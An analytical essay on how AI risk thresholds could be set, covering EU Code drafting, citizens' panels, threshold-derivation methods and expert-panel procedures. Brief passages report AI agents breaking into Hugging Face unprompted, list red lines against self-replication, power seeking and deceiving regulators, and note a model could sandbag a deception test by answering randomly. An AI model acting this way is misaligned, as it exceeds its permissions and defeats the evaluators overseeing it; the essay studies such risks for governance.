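Companies that develop general-purpose models could attend the working groups like everyone else, and they also had separate workshops with the chairs in each round. The European Commission explained that the Code was mainly addressed to these companies. Consulting them closely makes sense because they know which tests are practical, and because a voluntary code would achieve little if none of them signed it.

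In April 2025, two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation into the drafting. Euronews (2025) reported their conclusion that tech companies had "enjoyed structural advantages". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes what the process was like for other participants:

- About 350 organisations could not attend the company workshops. The Commission had promised to share the minutes with all participants, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, but the investigators' sources said that this did not happen.
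- In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments.
- The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not receive one. Its secretary general wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies.
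- Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Both complaints could be accurate, because developers were a small minority in the large meetings but had the chairs' attention in the workshops.

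The investigators also found that Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk instead of one that every company must assess. The chairs made this change in the third draft, though that doesn't prove that the lobbying caused it. *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, gives the drafters' explanation that people put these models to many uses that developers know little about, so the businesses behind those uses should be responsible for the harm. The final Code still leaves fundamental rights off the mandatory list, but it requires developers to look for other risks that could be systemic.

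Leading American companies apparently kept some privileges until the end, including one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest text, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that model providers had "obtained important concessions". He also said that the final text contained important protections for fundamental rights and copyright.

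Lobbying during the drafting is a less likely explanation for why companies define the risk tiers. Corporate Europe Observatory does not mention the tiers, and the first draft already left them to companies when the chairs had held only one workshop with companies. It may matter more that the Code is voluntary. A civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" if companies refused to sign. An international body that wanted companies to accept a common threshold voluntarily would have the same problem.

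Better access for other participants would still help, and much of it would be easy to provide. The AI Office could publish workshop minutes promptly and meet civil society groups after the first draft instead of the third.

### Choosing citizens by lot

The Code's participants took part because they or their employers had an interest in the subject, whereas a citizens' panel is meant to include people who would never answer a call for participants. Organisers usually invite a large random sample of residents. They then draw lots among those willing to take part, using quotas or targets for characteristics such as age, sex and education so that the panel resembles the population.

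In November 2025, a research centre at the technical university EPFL worked with the University of Geneva to bring together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the selection in unusual detail. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 or over. Of these people, 734 answered a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those respondents said they could attend all four days. The organisers then held a weighted draw, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection to meet targets for age, sex, education and political views. When someone dropped out, the organisers drew a replacement the same way.

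| | Answered the questionnaire | Volunteered | Took part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Placed themselves on the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Lived in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The volunteers were more educated and less right-wing than those who answered the questionnaire, and more of them lived in Vaud, where EPFL is. The weighted draw reversed the difference in education and reduced the other two. It could not correct for unmeasured differences, such as how strongly people felt about AI. About 90% of those invited never replied, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put some of them off. The panel was much more diverse than the respondents to the OECD's consultation, but it was not fully representative of the Swiss population.

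### What the Swiss panel did

Participants spent most of the first day in briefings. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works and what resources it needs, and two members of the national parliament discussed regulation and security. On the second day, participants questioned experts and worked in small groups to identify the issues that mattered most to them. They voted on their preferences and ended the first weekend with eight clusters of issues.

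Two weeks later they reduced these to five issues and divided into groups, one for each. The groups drafted objectives and proposals. All 40 participants then discussed them, voting where they had to choose between proposals. The organisers edited the text on a large screen so that everyone could check the wording. The report gives the total as 20 proposals, though only 19 are numbered in its English version.

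Participants called for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. They also wanted to limit AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously. This proposal resembles a red line, but it does not specify how much autonomy is too much. None of the proposals contains a threshold for catastrophic risk.

The Swiss public did care about the danger. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Only 10% had high or very high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities. People who answered this way would probably not want companies to decide what risk is acceptable. But the organisers had asked the panel to choose its own priorities, and four days to discuss the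 whole of AI left little time for any single danger.

In a questionnaire at the end, 39 participants gave high scores for respect and neutrality. On average, they also reported a more favourable view of AI than before. There was no comparison group, so the change could have come from the briefings, the discussions or simply learning more about the subject. It still points to a weakness of such panels, which is that participants can judge whether a speaker seems fair but find it much harder to notice what the speaker has left out. An AI research centre organised this event, and one of its professors gave the main briefing. One proposal asks for long-term funding for AI research and names EPFL as an example recipient.

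Other panels have had narrower tasks. In spring 2026, 29 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington State, spent about 40 hours over three weekends drafting recommendations on how their county government should use AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) describes a citizens' jury in Brussels that considered whether and how an AI system should distribute electricity during shortages. Engineers can calculate how much power is available, but they have no special expertise in deciding whose supply should be cut first.

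### Can citizens judge acceptable risk?

The same division of work could apply to thresholds. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values.

Take a model that would speed up medical research but also make a biological attack more likely. A decision about its release involves several questions:

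| Question | Type | Who could answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much more likely would an attack become? | Technical | Experts in biology, security and AI |
| How many people would an attack probably kill? | Technical | Experts in public health |
| How many lives might faster research save? | Technical | Medical researchers and economists |
| Is one attack that kills 1,000 people worse than 1,000 separate deaths? | Value | Citizens |
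| How large must the benefits be if other people bear the risk? | Value | Citizens |

Citizens need to understand the experts' answers to the first three questions before they can answer the last two, and a briefing is meant to explain those answers. But citizens could propose a limit before the experts agree on how likely an attack is, because the limit does not depend on that estimate. If the benefits are uncertain, organisers could ask for a separate limit under each of several assumptions about them.

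The Swiss panel made both a value judgement and a technical proposal. Its members wanted people to be able to tell human work from AI output, which is a sensible aim. They suggested a label with a tamper-proof digital signature, perhaps using a blockchain. This proposal was weaker than the aim, because a signature can show who vouched for a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but cannot prove that the person made it without AI.

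Very small probabilities are a more serious difficulty. Most people, including many experts, have little feel for the difference between one in 100,000 and one in a million, and the way organisers present the figures could easily change a panel's answer. A yearly chance of one in 100,000 that an attack kills 1,000 people averages out to one death a century, which sounds trivial, but a detailed description of the attack would make the same risk sound intolerable. A panel should see both descriptions and hear from people who disagree about the danger. Organisers could also put the same question to several panels with different briefings and check whether the answers were similar.

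Citizens without technical training can probably help decide what risk is acceptable, provided they don't have to estimate the risk themselves. This is untested for AI catastrophes, since apparently no one has asked a citizens' panel to recommend an AI risk threshold. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) came somewhat closer by asking members of the public which AI risks mattered most to them. They cared more about good governance than about specific risks. Even a clear ranking would not have produced a threshold, because people can agree that biological weapons are the worst danger without agreeing on what chance of an attack they would accept.

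## How a threshold value is derived

Whoever chooses a threshold needs a reason to prefer one number to another. Regulators of dangerous industries have relied on expert judgement, limits already in force elsewhere, comparisons of costs and benefits, and the risks that people accept in daily life. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts gave lukewarm support to the first three and no overall support to the fourth. Each method can produce a number, but each has problems when the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened.

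### Expert judgement

Food regulators, who rely heavily on experts, limit many chemicals by setting an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) lists these intakes among the US Food and Drug Administration's numerical limits.

To find the limit, toxicologists give animals different doses of the chemical and look for the highest dose that causes no observable harm. They then divide this dose by a safety factor, usually 100. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another allows for some people being more sensitive than others. For the sweetener aspartame, international experts started from a no-effect dose of 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and set the limit at 40.

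The no-effect dose comes from an experiment, but the two factors of ten it is divided by are a convention. Experts chose round numbers that seemed cautious enough. Deciding how cautious to be is partly a value judgement, and leaving that judgement to toxicologists does little harm when too much caution just means a less sweet drink.

Leaving the decision to experts is much harder to justify when too little caution could cause mass deaths and too much could delay a cure for a disease. AI specialists' tolerance for risk has no special authority, and people who have built a career in AI probably expect more from it than others do. They may also misjudge what a loss would mean in other countries. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that infrastructure damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic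 in a poorer one. Asking more experts does not help if they all share the same bias.

There is also no AI equivalent of the no-effect dose. Toxicologists can find that dose by testing higher and higher doses until the animals fall ill, but nobody can run a series of biological attacks to find out how capable a model must be before it helps an attacker.

### Limits from other industries

US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core damage event (an accident that damages a reactor's fuel) per 10,000 reactor-years. A country whose 100 reactors only just met this benchmark would expect one such accident a century. Behrens and Özcan give a US limit of one in a million per reactor-year for a large release of radioactive material. They also report that France's limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the US one.

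The aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is stricter still. An aircraft would have to fly nonstop for 114,155 years to reach a billion hours (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*).

European guidance on aircraft certification explains how the aviation figure was derived. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with about a tenth of these accidents caused by faults in aircraft systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per ten million flight-hours from all system faults together. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic faults. Dividing the allowance equally among them gave a limit of one in a billion flight-hours for each fault.

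An AI regulator could not start this way, because AI has no comparable accident record, but it could borrow an existing limit. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many set the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year. One advantage of a borrowed limit is that people have already lived with it and critics have had time to find its faults.

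But a borrowed limit also carries assumptions about how bad an accident can be. The Dutch nuclear regulator, for example, uses a formula that makes the limit 100 times stricter for every tenfold increase in deaths:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest acceptable probability per year |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

This formula is reasonable for a power station, whose worst accident would affect a limited number of people. For an engineered pandemic that killed ten million people, it would set a limit of a one in 100 quadrillion chance per year. No assessor could show that an AI developer met that limit. A regulator could choose a less strict formula, but would then be making a new value judgement instead of adopting an existing one.

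It is also unclear what an AI limit should apply to. Limits per reactor-year or flight-hour are tied to the amount of activity, whereas an AI limit could apply to each model, each company or all the world's models together. If a limit allowed each of 20 models to add a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, together they could add a 1 in 500 chance per year.

US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total about the same. Koessler and colleagues conclude that a threshold covering fewer scenarios should be stricter, because it governs a smaller share of the overall risk.

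### Costs and benefits

A third method is to accept a risk if the benefits are large enough. Few regulators seem to have done this systematically. Koessler and colleagues describe one exception in shipping. Regulators calculated aviation's economic benefit for each death it risks, using company revenue to measure benefit, and then applied the same ratio to ships. They chose aviation for its good statistics and excellent safety record. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because a company may earn very little from a scientific discovery that benefits everyone.

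A deeper problem with this method is that it compares total benefits with expected losses, regardless of who gains and who loses. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $10 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The method would allow any yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in 1,000, the point at which the expected loss equals the benefits. If the benefits were ten times larger, it would allow a chance of up to one in 100. The people who died might have gained nothing from the model and never agreed to the risk.

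The inputs are also very uncertain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes cost-benefit analysis as a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because many harms are hard to quantify. It also discusses robust decision making, in which analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for one that performs acceptably across them. Planners use it for climate and disaster risks, but its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

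Many regulators give costs a smaller role by setting two limits. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. Regulators call this making the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The principle stops a company from justifying a very high risk by pointing to large profits or benefits, but critics find it vague and say it can discourage innovation. Regulators also need another method to set the two limits.

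Raman and colleagues think no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues think benefits should always count when regulators define a threshold, though perhaps not when they apply it. The two positions could be partly reconciled if a society considered benefits when deciding which risks are intolerable, then refused to reopen the question each time a company has a promising model.

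### The risks of daily life

Some regulators have studied the risks people run in ordinary activities such as driving and inferred how much risk they would accept from a new technology. US nuclear regulators similarly decided that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already faced. At the time, an American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, so the limit for a plant was about 5 in 10 million.

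The core damage benchmark is partly a practical stand-in for goals of this kind, because engineers can estimate the chance of core damage more reliably than the number of people who would later die of it.

People do not necessarily accept a risk just because they face it. Many drive because they have no other way to get to work, and few know the odds. Even knowingly accepting the risk of everyday accidents, which usually kill only a few people at a time, would not mean accepting a risk of mass death. Suppose AI gave each of the world's eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. That could mean about 8,000 separate deaths a year, or a one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone dies at once. Both cases are equal under a limit on individual risk, though most people would surely find the second much worse.

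Limits from other industries are probably the most useful starting point for AI, because they show what regulators have been willing to defend in public. They can provide a range, but someone still has to choose a number within it and decide how much stricter to be about accidents that kill millions.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

When Koessler and colleagues advised companies in 2024 to use risk thresholds in setting capability thresholds, they took as a precedent the US nuclear regulators who use safety goals to help decide what equipment and procedures a plant needs. Their proposal has three steps:

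1. Define the risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the ways in which a capability could lead to harm.
3. Use the risk model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold unless the developer added safeguards.

In the first step, regulators choose a number and decide what period, area and kinds of harm the limit covers. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit companies' planning, but it would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. US nuclear regulators consider risks to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles, whereas an AI limit may have to cover the whole world. Regulators also need to decide whether to count indirect harms, such as those to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

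AI has too many uses for anyone to build a complete risk model, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few important scenarios. They also want companies to consider how likely each scenario is, because a capability threshold based only on what could go wrong may be too strict.

Koessler and colleagues would let the calculation inform the capability threshold but not determine it. A company could keep its existing threshold if it had good reason to think the risk estimate was unreliable, or if the capability had large benefits. This flexibility makes sense while estimates are poor, but it gives a company an easy excuse to ignore an unwelcome result. A regulator could at least require the company to publish the estimate and its reasons for setting it aside.

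### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most one in 10,000 a year to the chance of a mass-casualty attack, and that people attempt such attacks 20 times a year. Dividing the allowance among the attempts gives the largest permitted increase in the chance that any one of them succeeds:

1/10,000 ÷ 20 = 1/200,000, or 5 in a million.

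An ordinary trial could not detect an effect this small. Researchers typically compare how well two groups of volunteers perform attack-related tasks, one with an AI model and the internet and the other with only the internet. At the permitted limit, the model would produce one additional success in every 200,000 attempts. Even if volunteers without the model never succeeded, those with it would have to fail about 600,000 times in a row before researchers could be 95% confident that its effect was below the limit.

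Researchers could instead test a single step at which people succeed fairly often, and ask experts to estimate the rest. Suppose the model helps only with growing a pathogen, and the chance that an attacker completes all the other steps is one in 10,000. A limit of five in a million would then allow the model to raise the success rate for growing the pathogen by up to five percentage points, because 5% of one in 10,000 is five in a million. A trial with about 700 people in each group would be large but feasible, and would usually detect a rise from 10% to 15%.

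The regulator now has a capability threshold, which requires further safeguards for any model that raises novices' success rate at growing the pathogen by more than five percentage points. But this figure depends heavily on the experts' estimate for the other steps.

| Chance of completing all the other steps | Largest permitted rise in success at growing the pathogen |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 percentage points |
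| 1 in 10,000 | 5 percentage points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 percentage points |

Experts could easily disagree by this much. Raman and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that estimated accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The upper figure is about 23 times the lower one, and other experts strongly disputed the assumptions behind both.

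The calculation also assumes that AI does not change the number of attempts. Suppose that one in 100,000 attempts would succeed without AI. If the model encouraged ten more attempts a year, the yearly chance of a successful attack would rise by one in 10,000, which is the entire allowance. A trial of volunteers' skills would not detect this increase, because the model would not have made anyone more skilful.

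### What later work changed

Koessler and colleagues described in general terms how to get from risk to capability. Murray and colleagues turned this into a detailed procedure in December 2025 and applied it to cyberattacks. They first choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. For each scenario they estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much damage a successful attack does. Unlike the invented example, this procedure allows for the possibility that AI increases the number of attackers.

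They first make these estimates for attackers who use little or no AI. They then choose measurable indicators, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, and ask experts how much a model with a given score would change each estimate. The experts give a most likely value and a range. A computer draws values from these ranges many times and combines them into a distribution of possible yearly damage.

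The result could be a statement such as "a model that scores above this level will, with 90% confidence, cause more than $1 billion in expected damage a year". A regulator with a risk threshold in dollars could then look up the score at which a model would reach it. The estimates could also be checked against events. If a risk model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and losses stayed flat, the risk model would contain an error. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

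Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have little data on harm from AI to test such models against. They do not claim that the method works for gradual harms such as job losses. Few people are expert in both AI and the relevant danger, so the paper also explores using language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. Using language models would make the work cheaper, but the comparison can cover only questions that human experts have also answered, and regulators may be reluctant to rely on AI for these estimates.

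Other researchers have worked on individual parts of the calculation. Murray and colleagues cite estimates by Luca Righetti and John Halstead of how a trial result would affect the probability of a catastrophe. One estimate is of how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. A regulator setting a capability threshold needs to work in the opposite direction, from the probability of a catastrophe to a trial result.

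*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) examines how to turn verbal thresholds for cyberattacks into quantitative ones. It uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events in which the probability of one event depends on others. When new evidence arrives, analysts can change one probability and see how the overall risk changes. The paper argues that a threshold becomes more specific and easier to quantify as it accounts for more elements of the threat, but it does not propose new thresholds.

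Company practice has changed less than the methods. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that developers still relied mostly on capability thresholds, and warned that safeguards are harder to justify and adjust when they do not correspond to a specific accident. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework a score of only 16% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the framework does not explicitly connect its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm.

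The choice of baseline has also become more of a problem. Companies compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. In the invented example, if a company released one model a year and measured each against the last, every model could add one in 10,000 to the risk and pass, yet after ten years the total increase would be one in 1,000. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular date or, more simply, at a world without AI assistance.

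### Red lines without probabilities

Some groups have tried to avoid these calculations by describing what an AI system must never do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
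- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

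The scientists did not have to agree on how likely any of these events was, which probably made it easier for people from rival countries to sign the same text.

But much of the difficulty lies in deciding what words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" mean. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 without anyone telling them to. The fourth red line concerns what a system is able to do, so this incident is evidence that developers are close to the line or have crossed it. To determine which, a regulator would have to decide how large a loss counts as serious and whether the agents could have caused one.

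The Beijing statement put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, for example through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A test can miss an ability that the system has, and a quantitative guarantee has to include a probability, so someone would still have to decide what chance of crossing a line is acceptably low.

### Raman and colleagues' "good, not perfect" thresholds

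Raman and colleagues tried to make such limits more usable. They work at the University of California, Berkeley, and they revised their February 2025 recommendations after a roundtable and a workshop with people from companies, universities, civil society and government. They recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including these five:

| Risk | A model reaches the threshold if it ... |
| --- | --- |
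| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | is substantially more useful than existing sources for planning or carrying out an attack |
| Cyberattacks | has enough expertise to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks |
| Loss of human oversight | can copy itself or substantially accelerate AI research |
| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive evaluators about its abilities or safety |
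| Economic disruption | can displace so many workers, without adequate support, that large groups have no means to live |

Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds that governments and companies can use now, with a margin of safety to allow for poor measurements. They recommend setting the threshold several levels before a capability that would be disastrous, such as self-replication. They advise an extra margin for models with released weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them after discovering a mistake. Their recommendations also cover manipulation, toxic content and discrimination, which most companies' frameworks do not.

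For weapons, they define "substantially" numerically. A model would reach the threshold if it raised an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of an attack, or if it took a novice halfway to an expert's level of performance and the improvement was at least ten points. They consider this standard cautious because it would take effect well before a model made novices as capable as experts.

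In the invented example, the standard looks much less cautious. If a model raised the success rate for growing the pathogen by 25 percentage points, it would raise the yearly chance of an attack by 1 in 2,000, five times the allowance. If it raised the success rate of the whole attack by 25 percentage points, 20 attempts a year would produce five more successful attacks.

Other assumptions would give other results, and Raman and colleagues did not derive their figure from a limit on yearly risk. The figure's main advantage is that researchers can test for it. About 40 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 35%. A rise of 25 percentage points is therefore a sensible level at which to demand action, but a model that stays below it is not necessarily safe.

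Small trials can also make a model look safer than it is. Raman and colleagues suggest that evaluators compare the threshold with both the average effect and the upper end of the confidence interval (the range of effects consistent with the data). Suppose a trial finds an average rise of 15 points, but the data are consistent with anything from zero to 30. The average is below the threshold but the upper end is above it, so the evaluators should test more people before reassuring anyone.

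Their number for deception is more tentative. A model with no idea whether it is being tested should guess correctly about half the time, so they propose treating a success rate of 60% as intolerable unless there is strong evidence that the model's goals are safe. They admit that a model that knew it was being tested could deliberately answer at random and score 50%, so they advise regulators to rely mainly on the verbal threshold.

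### Interim thresholds

If the first thresholds are likely to be wrong, governments and companies can adopt them provisionally. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects developers to regularly reassess and revise capability thresholds and safeguards. It argues that developers can set thresholds for current models and those that will soon follow, but cannot easily foresee which safeguards will suit much more capable ones. Thresholds may also need revising as society adapts. For example, better screening of DNA orders could make a given level of biological knowledge less dangerous.

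A company that is about to exceed its own threshold will be tempted to loosen it. Food regulators also revise acceptable daily intakes, but ideally because a new study has changed the no-effect dose, not because a manufacturer wants to sell more of the chemical. An AI regulator could reduce the temptation by fixing review dates in advance, stating what evidence would justify a change, and keeping the old threshold in force until it approves a new one.

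It also helps to keep the risk threshold separate from the capability threshold. In the invented example, if intelligence agencies found that people attempted 40 attacks a year instead of 20, the permitted rise in success at growing the pathogen would fall from five percentage points to two and a half. The regulator would tighten the capability threshold, but the public would not have to decide again how much risk to accept.

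## How panels settle disagreement among experts

Experts who study the same evidence about a possible catastrophe can still give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Suppose a regulator requires further safeguards for any model that raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than one in 1,000. It asks five experts about a new model, and they give these invented answers:

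| Expert | Estimated increase in the yearly chance of an attack |
| --- | --- |
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| B | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 1 in 10,000 |
| D | 1 in 1,000 |
| E | 1 in 100 |

Expert E puts the model at ten times the threshold, Expert D puts it exactly at the threshold, and the other three put it well below. How the panel handles this disagreement affects what the regulator hears. The UN Panel looks for wording that its members can broadly accept. At the Safety Report, the chair decides and advisers can record their dissent. Researchers who run expert elicitations collect numbers and combine them with a formula.

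### Consensus text at the UN Panel

The UN Panel wrote its preliminary report in the three months after its first meeting in March 2026. Members split into seven working groups, and everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent editorial decisions. The panel held more than 60 virtual meetings and one three-day in-person meeting (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

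The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Co-chair Maria Ressa said the Panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National. Neither description specifies how many of the 40 members must agree. The Panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write its rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

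Ressa told the General Assembly in a briefing on 19 June that "consensus has a cost" because 40 scientists who must agree will build towards the centre (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, an automatically generated record). She told governments to read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

The five experts could also agree that the model raises the risk by at least one in a million, since even A believes that. But that statement would be useless to a regulator whose limit is one in 1,000. If they agreed instead that the risk is "uncertain but potentially serious", the regulator would not learn that one of them thinks the model is far over the limit.

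The UN Panel's report has a similar problem with biological attacks. It says that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. That may well be the most the evidence supports, but it doesn't show whether the members' own estimates differ by a factor of two or 10,000.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticise the Panel for playing down disagreement when its mandate is to document it. They want the Panel to publish its definition of consensus and explain how it treats minority positions. The criticism seems fair, although three months left little time to write rules. Readers can tell from Ressa's warning that some members are more worried than the text suggests, but not how many members or how much more worried they are.

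Findings reached by consensus are harder to dismiss. The Panel has members from the United States, China and Russia, so none of those governments can easily describe the report as a rival's propaganda. Ressa said that differences between nations were not the hardest part of the work.

### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

At the IPCC, governments and scientists must agree on the summary for policymakers line by line, a process the IPCC (2018) calls "approval". Governments only "accept" the scientists' full assessment, which means they agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced (IPCC, 2024). After acceptance, authors can make substantive changes to the assessment only to keep it consistent with the approved summary, and they must list those changes in writing. Wording that governments negotiate can therefore lead to edits in the scientists' chapters.

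Approval is slow. Bomzan (2022), in *IPCC*, reports that governments and authors spent 14 to 27 February 2022 on a 35-page summary of climate change impacts, covering about two and a half pages a day. They argued at length over the phrase "losses and damages", which matters to poorer countries seeking money for the harm they suffer.

The approval process also gives governments a chance to weaken the text. Delegates spent a week on the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concludes that the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and other large emitters and fuel producers weakened the summary's message. The article relies on the only media outlet allowed to observe the session. IPCC leaders long denied that this happens. *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter, quotes John Houghton, a senior IPCC scientist, who wrote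 in 2007 that nobody had changed a summary for political or ideological reasons. The chapter adds that social scientists have increasingly challenged such claims.

No single government has a formal veto at the IPCC. Its principles, reprinted by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016), require governments to make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they explain the differing views and, on request, record them. But governments presumably prefer to keep negotiating, since a summary full of recorded objections would carry much less weight.

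In return for this effort, governments get findings that are hard to disown. *Governmental approval* describes a general expectation that nobody can question an approved statement in other international forums, especially the UN climate talks. But governments might struggle to approve an estimate of AI risk. If five governments each favoured a different expert from the example, they might not approve any number.

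### A chair who decides

The Safety Report's advisers also aim for consensus, but its chair can end an argument. The UK government set out the procedure in February 2024:

1. The advisory panel meets at least twice to comment on drafts.
2. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the advisers to an agreement.
3. If the advisers still disagree after their meetings, the chair decides.
4. The advisers see a near-final version. Any who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

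The UK government wrote these rules for the first report. It confirmed that the January 2025 edition followed them (UK government, 2025), and in July 2025 it still described recorded dissent as an option.

If the five experts were advisers to the Safety Report, the chair might give C's estimate of one in 10,000 as the most plausible, and E could add a footnote putting the risk 100 times higher. The regulator would see both a usable estimate and a serious warning. A busy minister might not read the footnote, but journalists, other scientists and the regulator's staff could follow it up.

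The published rules give only the advisers the right to a footnote, with no equivalent for writers or outside reviewers who think the chair has made a mistake. The report must explain where and why experts in the wider field disagree, which gives writers and reviewers some protection, but the chair has the final say on that explanation too.

A chair can settle a disagreement quickly, but people have to trust the chair. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has warned about catastrophic risks from AI for years, so a government that considers such fears exaggerated could attribute an alarming conclusion to his views rather than to the evidence.

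Morse and colleagues proposed a mixture of these procedures for the UN Panel. The experts would agree on the main report by consensus but include every credible position, while working groups could approve their own reports by a two-thirds majority. Any state on the proposed council could add a dissenting footnote, but the industry and civil society councils could add one only if their members were unanimous. The unanimity rule would probably exclude most warnings from within industry, because a single company could block them.

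Panels can also vote. The European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires the panel that advises on the AI Act to have voting rules, including a silence procedure, in which a proposal typically passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Voting is fast and easy to understand, but it ignores how strongly each side disagrees. Three of the five experts would vote that the model is below the threshold, and E's vote would count no more even if E thought an attack was certain.

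### Delphi surveys

In a Delphi study, a common form of expert elicitation, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, they see the group's answers and reasons and can revise their own. This helps remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding a question. Anonymity also makes it easier to give an unpopular answer, particularly for someone whose employer would dislike it.

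Murray and colleagues used a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) for their work on cyberattacks. Each expert studies the risk model alone, makes an estimate and writes down the reasons. The group then discusses the estimates its members disagree on most. Finally, the experts make second estimates, which the organisers combine. Nobody has to agree with the group or change their first answer.

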